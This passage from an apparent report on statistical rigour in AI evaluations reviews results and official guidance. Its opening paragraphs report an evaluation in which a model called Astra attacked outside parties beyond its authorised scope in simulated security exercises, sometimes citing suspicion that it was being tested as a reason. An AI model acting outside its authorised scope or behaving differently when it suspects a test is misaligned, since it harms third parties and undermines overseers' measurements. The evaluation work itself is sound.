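Adding one sentence to the instructions, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", reduced attacks in those scenarios from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If the runs were independent, the confidence intervals would be 38% to 65% and 3% to 19%. But there were only ten scenarios. If runs of the same scenario tended to go the same way, the change would be more like a drop from about five scenarios in ten to one, which is not statistically significant with so few scenarios. We would need the counts for each scenario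 to tell which case is closer. Either way, the added sentence did not prevent every attack.

Souly and colleagues think the main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation. It discussed this possibility more often than the older models did, and sometimes gave it as a reason for attacking. Recognising a test could therefore have raised its measured rate instead of lowering it. They can't say how much of the difference between models this explains. They also point out that attacking outside the exercise breaks the instructions whether or not the target is real.

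OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than Sol does. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Both results can be correct because they cover different populations of tasks. A model could behave better in everyday programming and worse when it is stuck on a security exercise.

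Even with 54,000 tasks, a reader needs the number of flags to judge how precise OpenAI's comparison is. If the flags fell from 20 to 10, p would be about 0.10, while a fall from 200 to 100 would leave almost no doubt that the drop was real.

AISI's evidence supports the claim that, in exercises of this kind and without OpenAI's filters, Astra attacks outside parties more often than Sol, but it does not establish that Astra behaves worse in general.

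### How common is sound practice?

Only 16% of the benchmark articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most give readers less information than the results above. The review covers articles only up to 2024, the year Miller's recommendations appeared, so it can't show whether researchers have since followed them. It also covers articles that introduce benchmarks, not the reports in which companies and institutes announce a model's scores.

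Those reports are uneven too. OpenAI's card gives 95% intervals for a set of fixed attacks on the model's safety training. When attackers can keep trying, it counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt, as in pass^k. The card also warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts do not represent average use. But in discussing a test with images, it mentions statistical significance only for the one category in which Astra did worse than Sol, though readers should expect the same test for the improvements.

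AISI's description of its time horizons is a better example of a qualified claim. AISI says that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if those tasks resemble the ones in AISI's test. The claim includes the population, the conditions and the success rate, and lacks only an interval.

### What official guides ask for

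Two official documents advise evaluators on these matters. NIST released a draft of its guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March and described the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The other guide, *Best Practice*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It appeared in July 2026 and still linked to NIST's draft, not to a final version.

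NIST's draft has a section on analysing and reporting results. As Princeton University's comment describes it, the draft separates variation between outputs from variation due to a hypothetical sampling of items, the distinction behind benchmark and generalized accuracy. It warns that an analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test conditions. It also suggests publishing results for individual items, which would let readers calculate paired and clustered errors themselves. (NIST's mixed models are in a separate publication, AI 800-3.)

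The Network's guide gives statistical advice on running a test but doesn't cover how to interpret the results. It advises evaluators to run each item several times, use power analysis where possible to choose the number of items, and report standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian intervals. They should also check a judge against human labels on a representative sample, and the guide suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to improve on the judge's scores. It also notes that pass@k and an average over runs measure different things, so evaluators should state which they report.

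One of its recommendations makes the final score less precise. The guide suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and the other 20% to 30% for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune on the items they report. With a benchmark of 500 items, that leaves 100 to 150 for the score, which at a pass rate of 80% raises the standard error from 1.8 points to between 3.3 and 4.0. The guide adds in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. With a small benchmark, an evaluator would often do better to tune on a few dozen items and keep the rest for the score.

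The guide does not cover which interval to use on a small test, how to handle clusters, paired comparisons and multiple comparisons, or when to stop collecting runs. When to stop is becoming a more practical question because AISI has released a tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the results did not determine the number of runs, so evaluators who use such a tool need a method that accounts for the stopping rule.

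The guide also excludes tests of agents, of how models tend to behave and of how much models help people. Each of the four results above belongs to one of these groups. The guide refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's example protocol and the work of Rabanser and colleagues for agents, and to guidance from the research organisation RAND for trials with people. It also states that many of its practices apply to agents. An evaluator with ten runs of one simulated network could follow its advice to report an interval, but the guide doesn't cover how far a result from one network extends to others.
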